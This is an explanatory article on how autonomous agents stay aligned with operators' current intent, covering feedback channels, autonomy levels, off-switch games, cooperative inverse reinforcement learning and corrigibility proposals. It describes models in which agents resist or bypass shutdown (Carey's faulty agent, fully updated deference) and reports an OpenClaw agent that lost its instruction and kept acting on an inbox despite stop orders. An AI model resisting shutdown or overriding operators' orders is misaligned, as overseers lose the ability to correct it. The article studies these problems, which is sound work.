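# Keeping autonomous agents in line with what their operators currently want: how human feedback works and how it fails

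## What does it mean for an agent to follow its operator's current intent?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task, without a person directing every step. Driverless cars and warehouse robots are examples. Recent debate has centred on programs that run on a language model and can open files, browse the web, write code and send messages on somebody's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment.

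The operator is the person or team whose wishes the agent should carry out. The operator's current intent is what they want now, which may differ from the last instruction the agent received because the work reveals something unexpected, circumstances change or people change their minds. An agent can act only on its understanding of what the operator wants. It uses human feedback, which includes instructions, approvals, corrections and answers to its questions, to keep that understanding up to date.

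### Words, meaning and present wishes

Suppose a company's shared storage is nearly full. On Monday the head of IT tells a software agent to "clear out the old files", a job that will take until Thursday. On Tuesday the finance department tells her that auditors are coming and will want the invoices from 2019. The agent has not reached those invoices yet, but they are old enough to fall under her instruction.

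The operator's instruction on Monday was ambiguous. "Old" could refer to when a file was created or when it was last opened, and "clear out" could mean delete, archive or move to cheaper disks. She only wanted to free up space by getting rid of files that nobody needs. On Tuesday she still wants that, except that the 2019 invoices must stay.

The first kind of failure, in which an agent follows the words of an instruction but misses the meaning, is familiar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An agent that interpreted instructions better would avoid that mistake, but it still couldn't learn about Tuesday's audit from an instruction written on Monday.

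In this case, her intent arguably never changed. If she wanted to delete "files that nobody needs", the request never included the invoices, and the agent simply lacked a fact that it might have found with access to the finance department's mail. Her intent would change if she decided on Wednesday that she would rather pay for more storage than delete anything. If nothing on the drive or in anyone's mail recorded that decision, the agent could learn of it only from her.

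Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later message superseded an earlier one from a source of equal authority if it contradicted the earlier one, overrode it or made it irrelevant. When the assistant couldn't tell whether a user had changed the subject, OpenAI wanted it to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using the time between messages as one clue. This is a sensible way to handle changes of mind, but it works only once the operator has sent the later message.

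The agent can try to fill the gap by predicting what she would say, and OpenAI's guidance allows this within limits. OpenAI replaced the 2025 text of its Model Spec in October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says that as models' actions become more consequential, they need judgement for situations that their instructions do not address. The new text also explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But in a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns equally against literal obedience and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user seems likely to regret an angry email, the model can raise that possibility,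 but it should not treat its forecast of her regret as a decision she has made.

The storage agent may therefore point out that finance records sometimes matter to auditors, but it must not quietly exempt the whole finance folder and leave the drive full. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that any one of several considerations would settle, so they give little help in difficult cases. It is surely a difficult case when an agent half suspects that its operator has changed their mind.

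### Trying to do what the operator wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known account of an agent that serves its operator's wishes. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants, but who can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or be wrong about what the employer wants at a particular moment. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

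Christiano illustrates the definition with an example he counts as aligned behaviour: A goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H actually prefers oranges. Philosophers would say that Christiano reads "what H wants" *de dicto*, as a description the agent aims to satisfy, whatever fits it, rather than *de re*, as the particular thing H wants, here the oranges. By the same reasoning, a storage agent that deletes the 2019 invoices on Wednesday without having heard about the audit may be perfectly aligned, even though the invoices are lost.

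Other researchers focus on the agent's conduct. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, describes the problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". An agent that destroys audit records fails that test whatever its motives.

According to Christiano, an aligned agent would also try to follow H's wishes about how to find out what H wants. It would decide whether to ask if H prefers apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its current guess and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, for instance by failing to see that H would have welcomed an interruption.

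Christiano himself lists several weaknesses in the definition. He calls it extremely imprecise, doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and finds "what H wants" even more problematic. Critics have asked how to distinguish an agent that is wrong about a person's wishes from one that is pursuing something unrelated. Others object that the definition treats urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as matters of mere competence rather than alignment. In practice, even an agent with good motives won't know about the audit during its four-day job unless somebody tells it.

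### Four channels of feedback

An operator can convey more through an instruction than through any other signal. She can set a new goal, add an exception or give a reason, and she can do so at any time. But an instruction covers only what she had thought of when she wrote it. The head of IT could not have exempted the audit files on Monday because she did not know there would be an audit.

Approval is a much narrower form of feedback, in which the agent describes an action and waits for a yes or no before acting. The agent can learn from a yes that the operator permits this action, as described, at this moment, but not that she prefers it to others it might have proposed. If she answers no to "Delete the folder of 2019 invoices?", the agent should leave the folder alone but can't tell why she refused. She may want to keep those invoices, or every finance record, or she may want no deletions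 during office hours.

An operator can correct or interrupt an agent without waiting for it to ask a question, so the agent can learn of problems it didn't know existed. "Stop" is quick to send and should be easy to act on, but it doesn't indicate what went wrong or what to do instead. Corrections and interruptions also depend on the operator noticing a problem. If she sends nothing, she may be content with the work, or she may not have looked at it.

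Asking the operator a question uses her time efficiently because her answer settles the exact point on which the agent was unsure. But what the agent learns depends on which question it chooses. If it asks whether "old" means untouched for two years or for five, it will get a useful answer but won't learn about the audit. "Has anything changed since Monday?" would be a more useful question, though asking it every hour would soon annoy her.

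Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between asking for approval and asking a question with a hypothetical agent that is writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. One version of the agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. Another asks what the user most needs from the report. The user can approve the format without thinking about what the report is for.

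### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in* the loop if she approves each action before it happens, *on* the loop if she watches and can step in, and *out* of the loop if she learns of actions afterwards. People debating autonomous weapons use a similar division, which Bonnie Docherty set out in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch: a human must initiate the weapon's action, can abort it, or plays no part in it.

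*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use. It traces the practice of grading machines by how much they do alone to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scheme itself uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the user's role.

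| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request | Direct the work and approve anything the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Edit the plan, change the agent's work, take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
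| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Accept, reject, supply passwords |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

At level 1 of Feng's scale, "operator" means a user who drives the work, whereas Christiano uses the word for anyone whose wishes the agent serves, at any level. "Consultant" also has two meanings. In Feng's scale, the consultant is a human who gives advice while the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, also covers an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names its levels after the AI's role, so the consultant there is an AI system that a human calls on for help.

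Levels 1 and 5 each match one of the three positions well. A level 1 agent does not carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them, so the user is in the loop. A level 5 user is out of the loop, apart from having an off-switch, which can end the work but cannot redirect it. At the levels in between, a person's position can vary from one action to the next. A level 4 user who has asked to approve every login is in the loop for logins but out of it for the choice of datasets. The storage agent might likewise need approval to permanently delete anything from the legal department's folders, but not to remove duplicates.

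Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell. On Monday, nothing marked the 2019 invoices as consequential.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. The paper accepts that involving a person may make the work worse, for instance where the material is too complex for her to follow. But even a user who could not improve the agent's report knows better than the agent whether she wants it. An agent's level of autonomy describes when the design brings the user in, but not how good her feedback is, so an agent whose approver reads every prompt has the same level as one whose approver reads none.

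### Open and closed loops

Engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which a machine follows a fixed plan whatever happens, from closed-loop control, in which it measures the result and adjusts. A heater on a timer comes on at six o'clock even during a heatwave, whereas one with a thermostat comes on only if the room is too cold.

The storage agent, like the thermostat, has a feedback loop, which runs between the agent and the drive. The agent lists the files, deletes a batch, measures the free space and chooses the next batch accordingly. A second loop, between the agent and its operator, has four steps: the agent acts, she sees what it did, she responds, and the agent adjusts. If she has sent nothing since Monday and the agent has not asked, it is running open-loop with respect to her wishes, however carefully it checks its own work. Sheridan's definition of supervisory control has the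 same two layers, in which a person intermittently programs a computer while the computer closes its own loop with the task.

An agent's skill in the inner loop does not make up for a broken outer loop, and it can make matters worse because a faster agent reaches the 2019 invoices sooner.

### Five ways feedback degrades

Return to Tuesday morning, when the head of IT hears about the audit.

Even if she writes to the agent at once, her message may come too late. If the agent reads its messages only between batches, and the current batch includes the invoices, it will delete them before it sees her exception. The delay is serious because OpenAI lists deleting a file, along with sending an email, among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse and call for extra care. If the agent had moved the files to a holding folder instead, restoring them after a late message would have taken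 a few minutes.

An agent can also lose a message that arrived in time. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software around it has to cut or condense the earlier part of the conversation. The 2025 Model Spec says that ChatGPT users may not know that this has happened or which parts the model can still see. The head of IT would remember her exception on Thursday and assume that the agent still had it.

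Something very like this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She had told an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced, she explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the condensing step, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then kept going despite three orders to stop, sent a minute apart. Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent attempted to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost.

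Feedback can also arrive promptly and stay in the agent's memory but be worthless because the operator didn't think about it. Suppose the agent asks for permission before acting on each folder, and "delete 2019 invoices?" is the sixtieth prompt of the day. The first fifty-nine requests were fine, and the operator clicks yes, only dimly aware of the audit. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and leave open how to prevent it. Experiments on approval prompts give some evidence of how common it is.

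If she has a dozen agents to look after, the storage agent is still right to ask about the invoices, but its question sits behind thirty others, some of them urgent. She would answer it carefully if she got to it. Until she does, the agent either delays the clean-up or guesses what she wants.

Sometimes the operator gives no feedback. She may be ill or on a plane, or she may think the agent finished on Monday night and see no reason to tell it about the audit.

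The agent often cannot tell these situations apart. An empty inbox could mean that the operator's message is late, that her queue is long, that she has forgotten the agent exists, or that she is happy with the work. If she does reply "yes", the agent sees the same word whether or not she thought about the request.

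## Why should an uncertain agent let a person correct it?

The head of IT can correct the storage agent only if the agent lets her. If its sole objective is to free up disk space, it has a reason not to, because stopping the job would free less space. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off if it could work out that this would keep the coffee from arriving.

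Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose that the agent should instead try to bring about whatever its operator wants, while remaining unsure what that is. What she tells the agent is then evidence about its own objective, which gives it a reason to listen.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The proposal builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behavior. Used naively, these methods could produce a robot that watches people in the morning, learns that they want coffee and starts wanting coffee for itself. They also assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who slows down, explains the steps and shows it where the spare supplies are.

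*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, represented by θ, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates those probabilities as it watches her act. Because both receive more reward if the robot learns θ, nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach.

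"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Making two staples would maximise the value of her own items, at 1.02, but the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply maximised reward.

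The model has a limitation that matters for an operator whose wishes change: θ stays fixed throughout the game.

### The off-switch game

The same team used this framework in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) to ask when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

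The robot doesn't know U, but it can work out the average of U over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians write this average as E[U]. Without asking, the robot can get the better of E[U] and 0. If it asks a person who judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

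E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is in every case at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

Suppose the storage agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. It estimates a 0.6 chance that deleting the folder is worth +10 to the operator and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20. Deleting the folder is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the agent asks an operator who never errs, she allows the deletion only when it is worth +10, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

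Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. She then allows the good deletion with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which is better than doing nothing if e is below about 0.43. The calculation changes a lot if the agent becomes more confident that the deletion is good.

| Chance that U is +10 | Act | Stop | Defer | Deferring pays while e is below |
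|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | about 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5e | about 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 0.02 |

The agent should defer less as it becomes more confident or the person becomes less reliable. With a confidence of 0.6, it should defer even to somebody who is wrong four times in ten. With a confidence of 0.99, it should overrule anybody who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, which is a high standard for a busy person clicking through prompts.

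Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of human error in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's estimate of U follows a bell curve, the gain from waiting is the variance of the estimate multiplied by how sharply the person's approval rises with U, minus the size of the average estimate multiplied by the chance that she overrules the agent. If her decisions had nothing to do with U, her use of the switch would give the agent no information about U, and the agent would have no reason to leave the switch working. Their example of a person who should not have a switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

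*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But designers cannot simply make the agent doubt everything, because an agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

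### Should an agent obey a mistaken order?

Besides approving or stopping proposed actions, an operator gives orders, some of which are mistakes. A driverless car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. With such cases in mind, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that inference.

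"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot can gain from this in the long run. But her orders are also noisier evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

This result assumes that the robot considers everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose the storage agent represents files only by age, size and date of last use, and the operator orders it to keep an invoice but delete a newsletter that matches the invoice on all three. No set of preferences over age, size and last use can explain her order,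 so the agent treats it as a slip. Adding irrelevant features to the model instead made the robot more obedient, which is the safer error.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how well its model accounts for them. If the fit is poor, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

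### When the agent's model is wrong

A shutdown command is most useful when something has gone wrong inside the agent, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about preferences may not help then. In Carey's game, which uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on θ. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the agent computes the −50 as +54.

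The faulty agent is still unsure about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence about it, but it now prefers the risky action to the safe one under both values of θ. If the human tells it to shut down, it updates its estimate of θ and carries on. In 5% of games she loses 50 as a result, which lowers the average by 2.5, and no strategy of hers can make up the loss.

Carey then gives the agent a hard-coded rule that it must shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one, which earns her 0.9 on average. This works only if the agent cannot avoid the situation in which it receives the command. When Carey adds a way around that situation, the faulty agent takes it. He also tries compensating the agent for the reward it loses by shutting down, but whether this works depends on whether the detour very slightly lowers or raises the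 agent's reward.

Milli's test might not catch the error either. Carey imagines an agent that cannot distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. Because the agent sees both as the same action, it predicts the human's choice perfectly and passes the test. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes.

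Carey chose his bugs to make a point, and real errors might be milder. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a mathematical analysis of how wrong assumptions about human behaviour affect the inferred preferences, suggests that even mild errors can have serious effects. The paper concludes that reliable inferences will be very hard to guarantee in practice, because no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

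### An agent that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it can learn from the person's answer. But it can also learn from her mail, her past decisions and the way she works. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may also resist shutdown earlier so that it can act on what it will have learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

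If the agent has learned the operator's wishes correctly, not much is lost, since it does what she would have told it to do. The danger is an agent that finishes learning and is wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it has a reason to ask, but no answer will persuade it to stop making paperclips. Gleave gives an everyday example in the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022). If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it may attribute your request to a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

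An agent has a further reason to defer if its operator's wishes can change. If she might decide on Wednesday to buy more storage, what the agent learned on Monday is no longer enough. Its uncertainty should grow with each day she is silent, so it never finishes learning what she wants. But its designers have to include the possibility of change in its model, because an agent that treats Monday's wishes as permanent will become confident and stay that way.

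Freedman and Gleave also show how deference can fail while the robot still has plenty to learn. They extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds and give the robot two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. If the game had only one round, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. The fix is to let the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off", so that the robot can tell a rejected proposal from an order to shut down.

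Human error and the burden of asking also give a robot reasons not to defer to people. People find a long plan harder to judge than a single action, so a robot that proposes long plans has more reason to discount their answers. If it proposes one small step at a time, it will ask permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate and touch a sofa cushion. At some point another question is more of a burden than its answer is worth, and the robot will act without asking.

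### When both sides know something

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but an agent that has just read ten thousand files knows things its operator does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each side has private information, and one of their examples involves deleting files.

The operator's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that deletes the files, written for one of those two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

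| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the agent asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because the worst old code can do is fail harmlessly. So the operator is better off when the agent sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

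Giving the operator more information can make the agent defer to her less. In a variant of the example, there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions respectively, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. While the operator can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, and the agent does best to ask every time. Asking about type A is worth 1 on average, compared with 0.67 for running it without asking.

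When she can see the full number, her best policy is to refuse only on 1.0, because type B does harm there. With type A, she now blocks a small gain on 1.0 and allows a loss on 1.1. The value of asking about type A falls to 0.33, so the agent stops asking about it. The overall result improves from 1 to 1.33, even though the agent defers less.

Extra communication can make an agent defer less for the same reason. The outcome of acting alone in a given case doesn't depend on how the operator answers questions. If a new message leads the agent to stop asking in that case, the operator's answers must have become less useful there, because she has adapted them to other cases that matter more. Garber and colleagues construct games where one additional message changes the agent from always asking to almost never asking. The effect disappears if the agent can report everything it has observed, since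 the operator can then make every decision herself. A short summary attached to an approval prompt doesn't report everything, so adding one could still make the agent defer less.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur outside constructed examples. They also point out that the common payoff may not capture everything the operator cares about, in which case a higher payoff is a weak reason to bypass her.

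### Making correction part of the goal

A different approach is to design the agent to stop whenever the operator tells it to, however valuable it estimates the action to be. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Compulsory deference does worse than letting the agent act when the agent's judgement is good. Take the deletion that has a 0.95 chance of being worth +10, and suppose that the operator errs one time in five. Acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so compulsory deference loses 1.1. But if the agent is overconfident and the true chance is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and deferring 3.2, so compulsory deference gains 5.2. On these numbers, it is the better policy if the agent is overconfident in this way more than about 17% of the time. Carey's findings make it risky for designers to assume that such overconfidence is rarer than that.

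In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deference comes first and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobedience. He proves that such an agent defers in a single round of Garber's game and extends the guarantees to longer games. The proofs assume that the agent has these objectives and don't cover how to train a language model to have them.

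Christiano expects corrigibility to follow from a more general motive. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes one version of his proposal, in which the agent mainly seeks its operator's approval for each thing it does. If the operator wants to be able to correct the agent, it will try to remain correctable. Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent would also help the operator fix its remaining flaws, so designers would not have to get it exactly right at the start. Critics reply that a fully corrigible agent may need a quite different design from a nearly corrigible one, so small corrections might never be enough.

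Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. In *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposal, he warns against training it as one desirable property among many, because an agent that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who interrupts that work. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large general-purpose models, whose overriding objective would be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Harms acknowledges that such a system would be just as obedient to a malicious operator. It would also need to distinguish informing its operator from manipulating her, and nobody has a satisfactory account of that distinction. Harms has proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility but doubts it captures what he means.

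Seth Herd's proposal is closer to how people already use software agents. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he suggests that developers of artificial general intelligence make "do what I mean and check" its central goal. The agent works out what the operator meant by her instruction and checks with her when that is unclear. It doesn't need a theory of her deepest values or a forecast of what she would want after long reflection, because she decides what she wants and can say so. The storage agent would ask what "old" means and then follow her answer.

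Critics object that the hard part is ensuring that an agent ultimately aims to follow instructions, not getting it to understand them. Herd agrees that this is difficult, but replies that following instructions is at least easier to specify as a goal than human values, and that an operator who notices a fault in time can still order a shutdown. The shutdown option doesn't help if the operator thinks the job finished on Monday night and so doesn't notice the fault in time.

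## How often must an agent hear from its operator, and what does delay do?

An agent that accepts correction can still receive it too late to save the 2019 invoices. The delay depends on how often the agent hears from its operator and how long each message takes to have an effect. Sending messages more often does not make up for a long lag before each one takes effect.

### Correcting an agent through a delay

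Suppose the agent deletes files that nobody has opened for 24 months, and the operator decides she would prefer 34. She doesn't send it a number. She watches what it deletes and keeps telling it to be more careful, more insistently the further off it seems. A standard equation for this kind of correction is

dx/dt = −k x(t − d).

Here x is the gap between the agent's behaviour and the operator's intent, and it starts at 10 months. The strength of her correction is k. If k is 0.5 per hour, she responds to a 10-month gap by raising the cut-off by 5 months per hour. The lag is d hours, so the corrections reaching the agent now are based on the gap d hours ago.

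The outcome depends on the product kd. If kd is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap closes smoothly. If kd is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the agent overshoots but eventually settles. If kd is above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

| Lag | kd | What happens to the 10-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 0.25 | It shrinks steadily, to 0.9 months after 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 1 | The agent overshoots by 5 months, then by 2.4 months the other way, and settles |
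| 4 hours | 2 | The agent overshoots by 15 months, then by 21 months the other way, and the swings keep growing |

With the four-hour lag, the operator's first corrections don't reach the agent right away, so she keeps asking for more caution at full strength. The gap closes after six hours, but another four hours of corrections have yet to arrive. After ten hours the agent is keeping everything opened in the past 49 months. She then asks for less caution, again for too long, and about seven hours later the agent is deleting files that somebody opened 14 months ago, which makes it less cautious than when she started.

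The lower limit is the largest value of kd at which the gap can shrink smoothly, in the form x = e^(−rt). Substituting this form into the equation gives rd × e^(−rd) = kd. The left side is never more than 1/e, so no such solution exists when kd is greater than 1/e. At the upper limit, corrections arrive exactly a quarter of a cycle late, so they are strongest when the gap passes through zero and carry it equally far to the other side.

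To avoid overshoot with a four-hour lag, the operator would have to reduce k to about 0.09 per hour, which means correcting less than a tenth of the gap each hour. She could instead keep track of the corrections already on their way, or give an explicit order such as "34 months", which might arrive late but wouldn't push the agent too far. The equation therefore suits repeated nudges, such as "be more careful" or "make it shorter", better than explicit orders. Late reactions can also mislead an agent during training.

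### Move and wait

People who controlled machines at a distance had to deal with delay long before software agents existed. A signal takes five or six seconds to travel to the moon and back through a relay satellite, according to *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970). Somebody on Earth steering a mechanical arm on the moon would wait that long to see the result of each movement.

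In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between a person's controls and a simple arm that could move in two directions and grasp. Most participants spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement, waited to see its result, and then moved again. Waiting kept their corrections from piling up.

Black repeated the work with a more capable arm. He created a 3.5-second delay by recording video on one machine and playing the same tape back on a second. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Everyone he tested moved and then waited, without being told to. At first their movements were too large in every direction, but they overshot less with practice.

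Each wait added slightly more than the delay, so the total time rose in proportion to the number of waits. Black's subjects could cross open space in a few large movements, but they needed many small ones to line up a peg with its hole. Ferrell could use people's performance without a delay to predict how long the same job would take with one. Likewise, if the storage agent stops for approval after each of 20 batches and every answer takes half an hour, the waits add ten hours to the job.

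The situation can also change while an agent waits for its operator to answer. Black's subjects had trouble holding the controls still for 3.5 seconds because breathing alone could shift them. Similarly, a drive may fill up while a storage agent waits.

*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews thirty years of attempts to make remote control work better despite delay. Predictive displays show the operator where the robot arm should be before the picture comes back. Supervisory control lets the machine do more on its own, from adjusting how stiffly it pushes against objects to carrying out larger parts of the job.

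The machine can then detect for itself that it has touched a rock, so the lag no longer affects how it responds to its task. The lag still affects messages between the machine and the operator, which are now less frequent.

### The cost of ageing intent

To find out how infrequent those messages can be, suppose that the operator's wishes follow a random walk, drifting constantly in no particular direction. If the variance grows by s per hour, the average squared difference between what she wants now and what she wanted t hours ago is s × t. Let w be the hourly penalty for each unit of squared error, and c the penalty for each check-in.

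The agent checks in every T hours and her answers take L hours to reach it. When an answer arrives, the agent's picture of her wishes is L hours old. Just before the next answer it is T + L hours old. The age of intent therefore averages T/2 + L, and the total cost per hour is

c/T + ws(T/2 + L).

Longer intervals mean fewer check-ins, but they also make the agent's estimate of what the operator wants less accurate. The combined burden of check-ins and errors is lowest when the interval T is the square root of 2c/(ws).

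Suppose the costs are in minutes of the operator's time, with c = 2 and ws = 1. The best interval is then 2 hours. If the lag is 3 hours, the costs per hour are:

| Hours between check-ins | Check-ins | Drift between check-ins | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 7.25 |

The lag causes a loss of 3 minutes an hour however often the agent checks in, even if check-ins are continuous and take no time. An operator who keeps finding her agent out of date may tell it to check in more often, but in this example that would take more of her time without reducing the largest loss.

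The exact interval matters less, since checking in twice or half as often as the formula recommends adds only half a minute an hour. The recommended interval grows with the square root of the time a check-in takes, so the agent should wait twice as long between check-ins only if each one takes four times as long.

Making mistakes less harmful helps more. Suppose the agent moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, so that each error does a quarter as much harm. The best interval doubles to four hours, the harm from the lag falls from 3 to 0.75, and the total falls from 5 to 1.75.

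### How often people look

The operator also has to keep up with the agent. In the 1960s John Senders studied how often people look at instruments. He started from the theorem that, to reconstruct a signal, an observer needs to sample it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes John Senders's experiments. Five students watched four randomly moving dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, where W is the bandwidth of the dial's signal in hertz. This is close to the 2W that the sampling theorem requires. But when five other students watched six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest about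 half as often. They may have looked at the slow dials more than necessary because they kept forgetting where the pointers were.

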